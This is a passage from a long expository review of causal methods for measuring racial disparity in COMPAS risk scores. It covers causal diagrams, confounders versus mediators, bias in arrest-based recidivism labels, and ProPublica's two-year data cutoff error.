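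Applied to COMPAS, the argument would be that segregated neighbourhoods, heavier policing and longer arrest records are part of what it means to be black in the United States. The arrow from race to prior record would then connect race to part of itself. The gap in scores would still exist, but nobody could divide it into one portion due to race and another due to the record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would draw a diagram of the social facts that make up a category and then debate which ways of acting on those facts are fair.

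Much depends on which features are part of the category of race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not offer a test for this. Removing an arrest from one black defendant's record does not change that defendant's race. They would answer that a category's meaning depends on society-wide patterns, which one person's record does not alter. This answer is a more persuasive objection to a hypothetical in which everyone has equal records than to one in which a single defendant has a shorter record.

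### Replies to the constitutive argument

Weinberger thinks the Royals example supports counterfactual tests. Giving a Non-Royal a cape and stick would show whether people on the pavement treat the two groups differently, though it would not explain why Royals rank higher. Weinberger argues that laws against discrimination need a test like this to distinguish an employer who rejects applicants because of their race from one who simply dislikes them.

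The two sides are closer than they may seem. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination empirically. But they insist that any test depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of how people should be treated in light of it. They complain that studies of perceived race rarely state either theory.

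Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, grant that social facts may be part of race but argue that race can still be a cause. They compare race to colour. If a bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one, it does so because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. These explanations belong in separate causal models, one with exact shades and one with broad colours. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but this is a problem only if shade and colour are in the same model. Race could likewise belong in a broad model, with appearance, ancestry, name and schooling in a detailed one. Modularity would then have to hold only within each model.

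The two models must also agree about the effects of interventions, a condition called causal consistency. Changing crimson to cyan and changing scarlet to turquoise both count as changing red to blue, so both should have the same effect on pecking. Race may not meet this condition. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically black university, could both suggest a black applicant instead of a white one. But employers might react differently to the two changes. Mossé and colleagues regard this as largely an empirical question and do not claim to have settled it.

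Mossé and colleagues also object to the earlier proposals. If names and schooling are part of race, they argue, then perceiving someone's race involves perceiving those too, so the same problem arises for perceived race. Weinberger treats such features as signals of race. Mossé and colleagues worry that this leaves race with little content besides appearance and ancestry, which amounts to rejecting the theory that gave rise to the problem.

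Their own solution could make sense of a total effect of race on the COMPAS score. But if the prior record is part of race, the two cannot be separate nodes in one model, and the effect through the record remains undefined. The coding of race adds another difficulty, because Plečko and Bareinboim put everyone outside the majority group into a single minority category. Changing a white defendant's race to "minority" could therefore mean any of several changes. If these would affect the score by different amounts, the estimate is an average that depends on who is in the Broward data.

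Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two questions about race as a cause. One is whether a black defendant would have received a lower score if they had been white in society as it is. The other is whether the defendant would have received a lower score if society had constructed race differently, for instance so that being black did not involve heavier policing. Changing the name on a file can help answer only the first question.

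### Race as a root node by convention

Researchers can use a causal diagram without claiming that race is a cause. In *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) study reoffending in the COMPAS data with a diagram that has no arrows into race. This makes race a root node, but only "by convention", because they choose not to model what influences it. They decline to call their result a causal effect of race.

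The method matches people by rank. Suppose a non-white defendant has five prior offences, which is the 80th percentile among comparable non-white defendants. The method replaces the five with the number at the 80th percentile among comparable white defendants, perhaps three. It replaces the mediators' values in the order of the arrows, so each replacement takes account of the earlier ones.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues then predict reoffending with two models, one fitted to non-white defendants and the other to white defendants. In an invented example, the non-white model predicts a 50 percent chance of reoffending with five prior offences and 42 percent with three, while the white model predicts 40 percent with three. The indirect part of the ten-point difference is the eight-point fall when the prior offences drop from five to three, and the direct part is the two-point fall from then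 switching to the white model.

This calculation describes how the two groups differ, so it does not require imagining a change in a defendant's race. Unlike Holland or Kohler-Hausmann, Fernandes Machado and colleagues have a statistical reason for being cautious about a causal reading. They would accept one if race were as good as randomly assigned, given measured background variables, and if nothing unmeasured affected both the mediators and reoffending. They do not claim that the COMPAS data meet these conditions. Someone who regards the prior record as part of race could accept their arithmetic and still reject the labels "direct" and "indirect".

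## Placing age, sex and criminal record in the COMPAS diagram

An analyst drawing a diagram of the Broward data must place each defendant's age, sex, juvenile offences, prior offences and current charge, as well as race. Researchers have placed these variables differently, and some of their choices change how much of the racial gap counts as an effect of race.

### The standard fairness model

Many analysts begin with a template called the standard fairness model. It goes back to a 2018 paper by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim, and Plečko and Bareinboim later set it out in full. The analyst sorts all the variables into four groups: the protected attribute (X), the confounders (Z), the mediators (W) and the outcome (Y). Z and W can each hold several variables or none. In the Berkeley case, sex is X, department is W, admission is Y, and Z is empty.

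The links between the groups are always the same:

- X → W and X → Y
- Z → W and Z → Y
- W → Y
- X ⇠⇢ Z

The dashed link allows for unobserved causes that X and Z share. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* that leaving out the link would be the stronger assumption. They use the template to train a predictor of reoffending on the COMPAS data.

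The template's main assumptions are about the links it leaves out. Race influences nothing in Z, nothing in W influences race or Z, and X and Z are the only pair of groups that may share hidden causes. The unrecorded addiction in the earlier example would violate the last assumption, because it affects both W and Y. With a hidden cause like that, the data may not be enough to separate the direct effect from the indirect one.

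The diagram remains valid if variables in the same group share a hidden cause. For example, an unrecorded factor could raise both the juvenile and the adult offence counts, as long as it had no other connection to race, age, sex or the outcome.

### Arrows inside the groups

The template does not specify any arrows inside Z or inside W. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that any two diagrams that sort the variables into the same four groups give the same direct, indirect and spurious effects, both for the whole population and for each racial group. The spurious effect is the part of the gap that comes from the confounders and is not an effect of race. The direct and indirect effects also stay the same among people of a given age and sex.

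To see why, write J for juvenile offences, N for the number of prior offences and D for the degree of the current charge. The calculation uses these three variables only through their joint distribution, which is the share of people of each race, age and sex who have each combination of J, N and D. By the rules of probability, one can build up this share in any order:

P(J, N, D | X, Z) = P(J | X, Z) × P(N | J, X, Z) × P(D | J, N, X, Z)

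P(J, N, D | X, Z) = P(D | X, Z) × P(N | D, X, Z) × P(J | D, N, X, Z)

The first line follows the order of events and the second reverses it, but the two products are equal, so an analyst who drew the arrows between the mediators backwards would get the same answer.

The analyst only has to place age and sex in Z and the five mediators in W, without deciding how to draw the arrows within each group, which saves a lot of work. The mediators are prior offences, charge degree and the separate juvenile counts in ProPublica's file for felonies, misdemeanours and other offences. There are 29,281 ways to draw arrows among five variables without creating a loop, and three ways to draw or omit an arrow between age and sex. Multiplying these gives 87,843 diagrams, all with the same group-level effects.

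The theorem does not extend to individual defendants or to groups selected by a mediator, such as everyone with three prior offences. Plečko and Bareinboim show that even a complete diagram is generally not enough to calculate effects for them. The arrows inside W also matter when dividing the indirect effect among the mediators. Fernandes Machado and colleagues do this, so they have to specify which mediators influence which.

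### Juvenile offences, prior offences and current charge

Plečko and Bareinboim place age, sex and criminal record in W. Race comes before all three in a person's life and could influence each of them, and all three come before both the COMPAS score and any later arrest.

The arrow from race to prior offences stands for several processes. Chiappa and Isaac point to policing that concentrates patrols and stops in a few neighbourhoods, where residents are disproportionately non-white and poor. Two people who behave the same way can then have different numbers of arrests. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) add that a racially biased judge may treat the same act more severely. The arrow also covers any influence of race on offending itself, for example through poverty or schooling. These processes raise very different moral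 questions, but the size of the effect through prior offences does not show how much each contributes.

The arrow from race to juvenile offences covers the same processes at an earlier age. Charge degree, which records whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour, depends most on the decisions of police and prosecutors. If they charge black defendants with felonies for conduct that would bring white defendants a misdemeanour charge, race influences charge degree.

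What the arrows from the mediators to the outcome represent depends on which outcome the analyst studies. If the outcome is the COMPAS score, the arrow from prior offences partly reflects the tool's formula, because the number of prior arrests is one of its inputs. If the outcome is recorded recidivism, the arrow represents whatever makes people with long records more likely to be arrested again. For example, a conviction may make it harder to find work, or police may watch people with records more closely.

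### Age and sex

A defendant's race does not determine their sex or date of birth, so Plečko and Bareinboim put age and sex in Z. Both are associated with the score. In the data of Rho and colleagues, defendants over 30 were 20 percentage points less likely than younger ones to score above 5, and men were 6 points more likely than women. Age is also an input to COMPAS, and older defendants have had more time to acquire a record, so arrows run from age to the score and to prior offences.

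The link between age and race is harder to explain. Growing older does not change anyone's race, so age is not a common cause of race and the outcome, and is a confounder only in the wider sense. Yet Plečko and Bareinboim tested whether race is independent of age and of sex in the COMPAS data, and rejected both hypotheses with p-values below 0.001. These associations are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values do not measure their strength.

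One possible explanation is history. Past migration and differences in birth rates and life expectancy can give racial groups different age profiles. Another is that the data include only people who were arrested. Imagine a town with 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people in each of two racial groups:

| | Arrested, younger | Arrested, older | Younger people as a share of those arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
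| White | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 67% |
| Black | 200 (20%) | 60 (6%) | 77% |

Race and age are unrelated in the town but related among the people arrested, because arrest is a collider between them.

Plečko and Bareinboim say that the dashed link does not assume any particular historical process. It can also represent selection by arrest, but only if the chance of arrest depends only on race, age and sex. In reality, the chance of arrest also depends on what people do, so Black and white defendants of the same age may differ in unrecorded behaviour, as the arrested members of groups A and B did in the earlier example. Adjusting for age would not remove that difference.

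Matt Kusner and colleagues argued instead, in their 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness, that the causes of a protected attribute should usually count as protected too. If a mother's race influences her child's race, for example, the mother's race also belongs in X. If every such cause were measured and included, no dashed link would remain. Plečko and Bareinboim object that data sets rarely contain all these causes. The Broward file, for instance, has no variable that explains why race and age are associated.

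An arrow from race to age, which would make age a mediator, is hard to defend as a causal claim. The file records age around the time of the COMPAS assessment, which depends on when the police made an arrest. But ProPublica's scores all date from 2013 and 2014, so a different arrest date within that period would change a person's recorded age by less than two years. If the police tend to arrest black people younger, race might seem to influence age, but unequal policing would mainly affect who is in the file.

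### How the published diagrams differ

An extension of the first invented model shows what is at stake. In that model, race adds one point to the score directly and two points through prior offences. Suppose that being under 25 adds another four points and has no effect on prior offences, and that 50 percent of black and 25 percent of white defendants are under 25. The age difference then adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 point, and the racial gap is four points in all. Analysts with the same data would divide this gap differently depending on their diagrams:

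| Assumed diagram | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age is a confounder | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Age is a mediator | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Age is missing from the data | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only dashed links connect race to the other variables | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Plečko and Bareinboim treat age as a confounder, so they classify any part of the racial gap that comes from age differences as spurious. Fernandes Machado and colleagues draw an arrow from race to age, so they classify the same part as indirect. They attribute about two-thirds of the disparity in recorded recidivism to the mediators, mostly to prior offences and charge degree. Age contributes modestly, so reclassifying it would probably not change their result much. Their breakdown is only descriptive, so the arrow does not commit them to saying that race causes age.

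Leaving other variables out of the data has the same effect as leaving out age. Chiappa and Isaac's diagram has an arrow from race to recorded recidivism that stands for the influence of neighbourhood. This influence counts as direct only because the data do not include where the defendants lived. With that information, an analyst could add neighbourhood as a mediator, and the influence would become indirect.

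Plečko and Bareinboim instead list zip code as an example of a confounder, and Rho and colleagues suggest it as a possible hidden cause behind a spurious path. In either role, its contribution to the gap is not an effect of race. As with socioeconomic position, this is plausible for the neighbourhood where a person was born but not for an adult's address, which race can influence.

The last row of the table corresponds to the diagram of Rho and colleagues. They did not sort the variables into the template's groups themselves but began with Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that looks for pairs of variables that become independent when others are held constant. It removes the links between such pairs and infers the direction of the remaining links where it can, allowing for hidden common causes. Rho and colleagues then added rules based on background knowledge:

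- No arrow runs between race, age and sex.
- No arrow runs from charge degree or prior offences to race, age or sex.
- No arrow runs from charge degree to prior offences, because the prior offences came first.
- Dashed links are allowed wherever they are possible.

The resulting diagram has no chain of forward arrows from race to the score, so any racial gap in scores is spurious under it. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5. Rho and colleagues estimate the spurious effect at 23 to 28 points, with 95 percent confidence. Their direct and indirect effects are exactly zero because the diagram rules out any effect of race on the score, whatever the data.

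This diagram is hard to reconcile with what is known about policing. If race does not influence prior offences, the association between them must come from something that influences both. A family's history might influence both, but unequal treatment by police and courts could not, because it is a response to a person's race. Rho and colleagues do include an arrow from race to prior record in the example that introduces their method. Researchers often cannot tell such an arrow from a dashed link by association alone. Rho and colleagues also reduced every variable to two values, such as more than two prior offences or not, and categories this coarse can make tests of independence misleading.

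Even a little background knowledge can considerably help an algorithm recover a causal diagram. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment that recovered diagrams of the COMPAS data twice, first with no background knowledge and then with race, age and sex placed before the juvenile counts, prior offences and charge. With this ordering, the researchers could estimate the bias of several classifiers with high confidence. However, the ordering does not establish whether age is a confounder, because it leaves race and age in the same tier.

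Some analysts avoid this question by treating age and sex as protected attributes alongside race. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) does this using a diagram from later work by Plečko and Bareinboim, in which dashed links represent dependence among the three attributes. Age is then more than a variable to adjust for when studying race. The study allows age to influence predicted recidivism only through prior offences and charge degree, not directly.

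*Technical Report* (2026), which analyses COMPAS with a method called causal ANOVA, also makes race, sex and age all root nodes, with arrows to prior offences and charge degree. If no dashed links connect the three, the diagram implies that they are independent, which contradicts the results of Plečko and Bareinboim's tests. According to the report, the diagram is not meant to capture every social or legal mechanism.

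### Automating the analysis with FairMind

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, prototype software that assumes the standard fairness model and computes the direct, indirect and spurious effects. A language model then writes a report from the results. The user must supply the data and name the outcome, the protected attribute, the confounders and the mediators.

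FairMind's internal network has arrows from the confounders to the protected attribute. For COMPAS, this would mean an arrow from age to race, even though age does not cause race. The arrow does not affect the results, because adjusting for age blocks the path between race and the outcome that runs through age, whether age and race are connected by an arrow or a dashed line.

How the user sorts the variables matters much more, as two of the paper's examples show. Both use the same American census data to measure the gap between women and men in the probability of a low income.

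| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Household relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
| Raw gap | About 19 points | About 17 points |
| Main component | Direct effect, about 16 points | Spurious effect, about 17 points |

The raw gap should be the same whichever variables the user picks, and the small difference probably comes from how FairMind smooths sparse data. The change in the main component is far larger. Berarducci and colleagues interpret the first result as partly a causal effect of gender and the second as showing "no substantial discrimination".

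Almost all of the spurious effect in the second example comes from household relationship, which records roles such as husband and wife. Gender influences which of these roles a person has, so the variable does not meet the template's definition of a confounder. Berarducci and colleagues treat household relationship as a mediator in a later example about race and income. Education is also doubtful as a confounder, because gender can influence how long people study and what they study. Plečko and Bareinboim include neither education nor family status among the confounders in their own analysis of census data.

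Berarducci and colleagues hope that a later version will use algorithms to tell mediators from confounders. Data alone will often not be enough, as the earlier poverty example showed. For COMPAS, the software would at least need the input that race comes before a person's criminal record, and someone would still have to decide how to classify age.

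## Recorded re-arrest as the outcome

The recidivism column in the Broward file comes from arrest and court records, so it reflects what police and prosecutors did as well as what defendants did. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) quote ProPublica's definition of recidivism as "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". ProPublica took it from a 2009 paper by Tim Brennan, Northpointe's co-founder, and two colleagues. An offence counts only if somebody notices it, an officer arrests a suspect and a prosecutor files a charge.

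### Conduct, record and score

Analysts often merge variables that need separate nodes:

- actual reoffending (Y*, read "Y-star"): whether a person commits a new offence within two years
- recorded recidivism (Y): whether the data show a new offence in that time
- COMPAS score (Ŷ): the rating given before any of this happens

Nobody observes Y* directly. The record depends on it, but also on policing, which race can influence:

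race → policing → recorded recidivism ← actual reoffending

"Policing" here stands for everything that determines whether conduct ends up in the record, including where officers patrol, whom they arrest and what prosecutors charge. Race can affect policing through the neighbourhood a person lives in or how officers treat them. Race therefore influences the record even though this diagram has no arrow from race to actual reoffending.

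Policing affects the prior record in the same way, and the prior record feeds into the score. A long record therefore predicts re-arrest partly because the same police practices produce both. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites the experience of Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested black men so often for trivial things that she learned little from three arrests on a black man's record, but she saw three on a white man's record as a sign of serious trouble.

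### The perfect-predictor argument

Chiappa and Isaac argue that neither Northpointe's test, calibration, nor ProPublica's, equal error rates, is appropriate if race influences recorded recidivism along an unfair path. Their argument uses an imaginary tool that predicts the record perfectly, so that Ŷ = Y for everyone:

1. The tool makes no errors, so its false positive and false negative rates are zero in every group.
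2. Everyone it flags has a new arrest and nobody else does, whatever their race, so it is calibrated.
3. Its predictions are identical to the record, so they contain everything that the unfair path contributed to the record.

A tool can therefore pass both tests and still reproduce the unfairness. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend. Police arrest 400 of the reoffenders in group x1 but only 300 in group x0, and they arrest nobody by mistake.

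| | Group x1 | Group x0 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reoffenders | 500 | 500 |
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 300 |
| People the perfect predictor flags | 400 | 300 |
| False negative rate, measured against the record | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, measured against conduct | 20% | 40% |
| Actual reoffenders among people not flagged | 17% | 29% |

When the tool is judged against actual reoffending, it misses twice as many reoffenders in group x0, and a low rating means something different in each group. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) likewise shows that a model can appear fair when predicting re-arrest but be unfair when predicting reoffending.

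The conflict between calibration and equal error rates matters for COMPAS, although Chiappa and Isaac conclude that it is irrelevant because a perfect predictor would remove the conflict but not the unfair path. COMPAS classifies only about two-thirds of defendants correctly, so a county using it still has to decide who should bear its errors. Chiappa and Isaac's argument does establish that passing these tests cannot show that a score is free of unfair influence, but not that COMPAS has such an influence or how large it would be.

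### What would have to be true of policing

The same record could have arisen without any bias in arrests. Suppose that 500 people in group x1 and 375 in group x0 reoffend, and that police arrest 80 percent of reoffenders in both groups. Then 400 and 300 people, respectively, again have a new arrest. The argument could still apply if, say, poverty caused by discrimination explained the difference in reoffending, but calling that path unfair would require a moral justification, which arrest statistics could not provide.

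Chiappa and Isaac infer that the racial groups' base rates do not reflect true rates of offending, mainly because patrols and stops are concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. For this inference to hold in Broward, the chance of a new arrest for the same conduct must differ by race, including among people who have already been arrested and scored. Concentrated patrols could cause such a difference for drug possession, which officers usually discover themselves, but they matter less for an assault that the victim reports. Black offenders must also be more likely to be arrested than white ones. If they were less likely, the record would understate the black group's share of offending.

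Suppose black and white defendants in Broward reoffended at the same rate and police made no mistaken arrests. Black reoffenders would then have to be 1.3 times as likely as white reoffenders to have at least one new arrest within two years to produce ProPublica's recorded rates of 51 and 39 percent. A smaller difference in the chance of arrest could explain part of the gap.

### Evidence on arrests for violent crime

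Some of the best data on this question are evidence against a large bias. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) calculated how often violent incidents led to an arrest, using about 3.5 million that police recorded in 16 states, not including Florida, between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white.

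| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults with a black offender and 5 percent of those with a white one, which pulled down the statewide rate for black offenders.

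Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Either would be a form or a consequence of unequal treatment, even though it would make arrests of black offenders less likely.

The researchers also tried to isolate the role of race with regressions that held constant the weapon, injury, location and other details. The association between race and arrest changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which incidents they included, so they reject any causal interpretation of it. An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger compared black and white people who had committed a crime together, which removes many differences between incidents. Fogliato and colleagues report that it found a slightly higher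 chance of arrest for the black partner, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite it for the claim that police are more than twice as likely to arrest black people for an offence.

Surveys of crime victims provide another check because they include crimes that nobody reported to the police. The racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe roughly matches the mix among people arrested, and some criminologists have concluded that arrests for violence are close to a racially unbiased measure of offending. Fogliato and colleagues reply that similar averages can hide large differences between places and types of crime. However, their own data cover only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

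### Evidence on drugs and minor offences

The pattern is different for offences that police seek out. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which black people make up 29 percent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. By these figures, black people have 2.9 times as many drug arrests per user as everyone else, though drug arrests also include arrests for selling.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used a national survey that asks people about their drug use, drink-driving and arrests. Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to be arrested for these offences. The researchers then estimated how such differences affect four risk scores used in the United States and Britain, not including COMPAS.

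Their method starts from a simple relation:

number of offences = number of arrests ÷ arrest rate

Ten arrests imply 500 offences if 2 percent of offences lead to an arrest, and 1,000 if 1 percent do. Zilka and colleagues used national arrest rates to estimate the unrecorded offences of 10,000 people with records in Harris County, Texas, and used a simulation to distribute these offences among them. They compared the scores of black and white people of the same sex and a similar age, matching them first on arrests and then on the simulated offences.

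On a scale from 0 to 100, black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people with similar arrest records. Among people with similar simulated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points. Matching on arrests made the scores look fairer because, by these estimates, white people had committed more offences than black people with the same number of arrests.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the arrest rates are national while the records come from one county, and no data show who committed the unrecorded offences. The black–white result persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions. The gap between Hispanic and white people showed no clear increase and was much less stable, partly because the survey of crime victims had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate separate arrest rates.

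Enforcement also changes over time. NPR's *2025 policing trend* (2026) reports an analysis by the advocacy group FWD.us, which found that US arrests for low-level offences such as vagrancy and drug possession rose from 2024 to 2025 while violent crime fell. This shows that a count of all arrests can move in the opposite direction from serious crime, but not whether minor offending itself rose.

### What this implies for Broward

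ProPublica's main measure counts both violent and non-violent offences, so evidence from violent crime alone cannot show that it is reliable. To show from drug arrests that it is unreliable, we would also need to know what the new charges were and how Broward's police enforced the law. Errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out in a single yes-or-no variable.

Two groups' two-year re-arrest rates can differ proportionally less than their arrest rates per offence, because people who offend repeatedly have many chances to be arrested. Suppose each offence leads to an arrest with probability 15 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other, independently of earlier offences. Among people who commit one offence, the first group's arrest rate is 1.5 times the second's. Among people who commit twenty, 96 and 88 percent are arrested at least once, so the ratio is only 1.1.

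Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate bias in arrests by comparing black and white defendants in the Broward data whose records are otherwise similar. They find a gap in recorded recidivism of 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. They note that another study found a racial gap of about 11 percent in pretrial detention, and call this similarity a strong indication of biased arrests, though not conclusive proof. The indication is weaker than they suggest, because unrecorded differences in conduct or circumstances could also produce the gap in re-arrest, and a judge's decision to detain someone is different from an officer's decision to arrest.

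*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* presents a more cautious method, which varies the assumed amount of bias in the re-arrest record and finds how much would overturn a conclusion about fairness. Readers can then judge whether that amount is plausible, even if nobody can measure the actual bias.

Adding more information to a score does not necessarily help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider a model trained to predict arrest that already includes a person's criminal record. The record is a collider:

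offending → criminal record ← neighbourhood

Two people may have the same record even though one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less, because police there record a larger share of offences, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests would then raise this person's score because of the neighbourhood, when it should lower the score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out any variable that, with the other inputs held constant, is associated with a higher chance of arrest but a lower chance of offending, or the reverse. COMPAS asks defendants whether there is much crime in their neighbourhood, but most of its questions do not affect the risk score, and this one may not either.

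### Selection and detention

Everyone in the Broward file had been arrested and scored. Because arrest is a collider, findings about these defendants may not apply to all residents, or even to everyone who offends.

What happened after the assessment matters too, because a person in jail has little chance of getting arrested for a new offence outside. Judges saw the scores when they decided on release, which adds another path to the diagram:

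COMPAS score → detention → recorded recidivism

If a judge detains someone because of a high score, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released. Released defendants are not a reliable guide to those detained, because judges also respond to things that aren't in the file, such as details of the case or signs of family support.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a score of 8, and 60 in each group would be re-arrested if released. Judges detain 40 people in one group and 20 in the other for the whole two years. They tend to detain the people at higher risk, so 80 percent of those detained would have been re-arrested if released.

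| | Group with 40 detained | Group with 20 detained |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 80 |
| Released people with a new arrest | 28 | 44 |
| Recorded recidivism among those released | 47% | 55% |

The score appears to correspond to a lower risk in the first group, although the risk was the same in both groups before the judges acted. Unequal detention could also hide a real difference and make a badly calibrated score look calibrated.

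ProPublica tried to account for custody by excluding time in jail or prison from the two years. But *It's COMPASlicated* reports that it is hard to tell how people who were in custody at some point were handled in the data. If the people missing from the data mostly had high scores, the remaining scores cover a narrower range, which can distort measures of how well COMPAS predicts. The two-year window also continues after some defendants' cases have closed. For a pretrial tool, an arrest after that point belongs to a new case and calls for a new assessment, so counting it tests the old score on something it was not meant to predict.

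### The two-year cutoff error

The file also contains a mistake, which the economist Matias Barenstein describes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica's criminal records ran to the end of March 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed the later defendants who had no new arrest but kept the rest, so for this period inclusion in the file depended on the outcome.

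The mistake left 998 extra recidivists in the two-year file. Removing them cuts the file from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the overall rate of recorded recidivism from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded recidivism | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| New arrest among those rated medium or high | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
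| New arrest among those rated low | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, all of whom remain in the file. The false negative rates hardly change, because 62 percent of the extra recidivists had medium or high scores, compared with 63 percent of the other recidivists.

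ProPublica's finding about unequal errors therefore still holds after the correction, and a gap of roughly 12 or 13 points in recorded recidivism remains, but the absolute risks look quite different. Among white defendants rated medium or high, slightly fewer than half had a new arrest, compared with nearly three-fifths before the correction. If black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, as assumed earlier, black reoffenders would have to be 1.4 times as likely as white reoffenders to have a new arrest, rather than 1.3 times, to account for the whole gap.

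The mistake also affects analyses of the COMPAS score, because the extra recidivists had higher scores than the average defendant. Without them, the share of defendants rated medium or high falls from 46 to 43 percent. Northpointe used the same file in its reply to ProPublica and did not notice the mistake. Barenstein also found an unexplained drop in assessments in June and July 2013, which was already in the data the county supplied.

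The race column also has weaknesses. Bao and colleagues point out that it treats Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity and has no category for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders. They also cite a study of other criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they labelled black.

### COMPAS as a benchmark

Researchers often test new fairness methods on the COMPAS data because earlier papers did. Bao and colleagues advise against using criminal justice data for such tests. A method that equalises errors in predicting recorded recidivism may leave errors in predicting actual offending unequal, and readers may mistake a technical comparison for advice on how courts should work. Some researchers treat a high-risk rating as the desirable result because "positive" is the technical name for that label.

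Bao and colleagues blame this partly on computer science conferences, where reviewers expect comparisons with familiar data and researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment. When a paper needs only a demonstration, they recommend a well-designed simulation, in which the researcher knows the true outcome. For work meant to influence courts, they recommend collaborating with criminal justice researchers who know how officials produced the records.

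They criticize papers that use COMPAS merely to show off a method, not research into the data themselves. A causal study of what produced the racial gap in Broward can count as research into the data, but they still warn against drawing broad conclusions about criminal justice from such a dataset. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts their concerns but uses COMPAS anyway, because its method improves on an earlier one tested on the same data. It presents the results only as a technical comparison and states that the data contain no reliable record of the truth.

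## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

After choosing a diagram and an outcome, an analyst works out how much of the gap between two groups is due to each kind of path. The usual definitions come from the 2018 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim that introduced the standard fairness model, and Plečko and Bareinboim later included them in a larger family of measures. Each definition compares two groups, at least one of them hypothetical, that differ in a single respect.

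This section uses an invented county as its example. The outcome Y is a high-risk rating, the only confounder Z is being young, and the only mediator W is having many prior offences.

| | White (x0) | Black (x1) |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 40% | 60% |
| Many prior offences | 30% | 50% |
| High-risk rating | 30% | 47% |

Within each racial group, long records are equally common among young and older defendants. The chance of a high-risk rating is

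P(high risk) = 0.1 + 0.05X + 0.2 × young + 0.4 × priors

where X is 0 for white and 1 for black defendants, and "young" and "priors" are 1 if the description fits and 0 if not. The average for white defendants is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30. For black defendants it is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.47, so the disparity is 17 points.

### Three switches

Imagine taking the white defendants and changing one thing at a time until their rate of high-risk ratings matches that of the black defendants.

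The direct effect comes from the first change. It is how much more often these defendants would get a high-risk rating if they were rated as if they were black but their records stayed as they are. W(x0) is the record a person would have if white, and Y(x1, W(x0)) is the rating that person would get if black but with that record. Y(x1, W(x0)) is called a nested counterfactual because it contains another counterfactual, W(x0).

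Direct effect = P(Y(x1, W(x0)) = 1 | x0) − P(Y = 1 | x0) = 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05

The "| x0" means that both averages are over white defendants, with the ages white defendants actually have.

To measure the indirect effect, we also let the record respond to race. Long records become as common as they would be if these defendants were black, and nothing else changes. Y(x1) is short for Y(x1, W(x1)), the rating when race has the value x1 along every path.

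Indirect effect = P(Y(x1) = 1 | x0) − P(Y(x1, W(x0)) = 1 | x0) = 0.43 − 0.35 = 0.08

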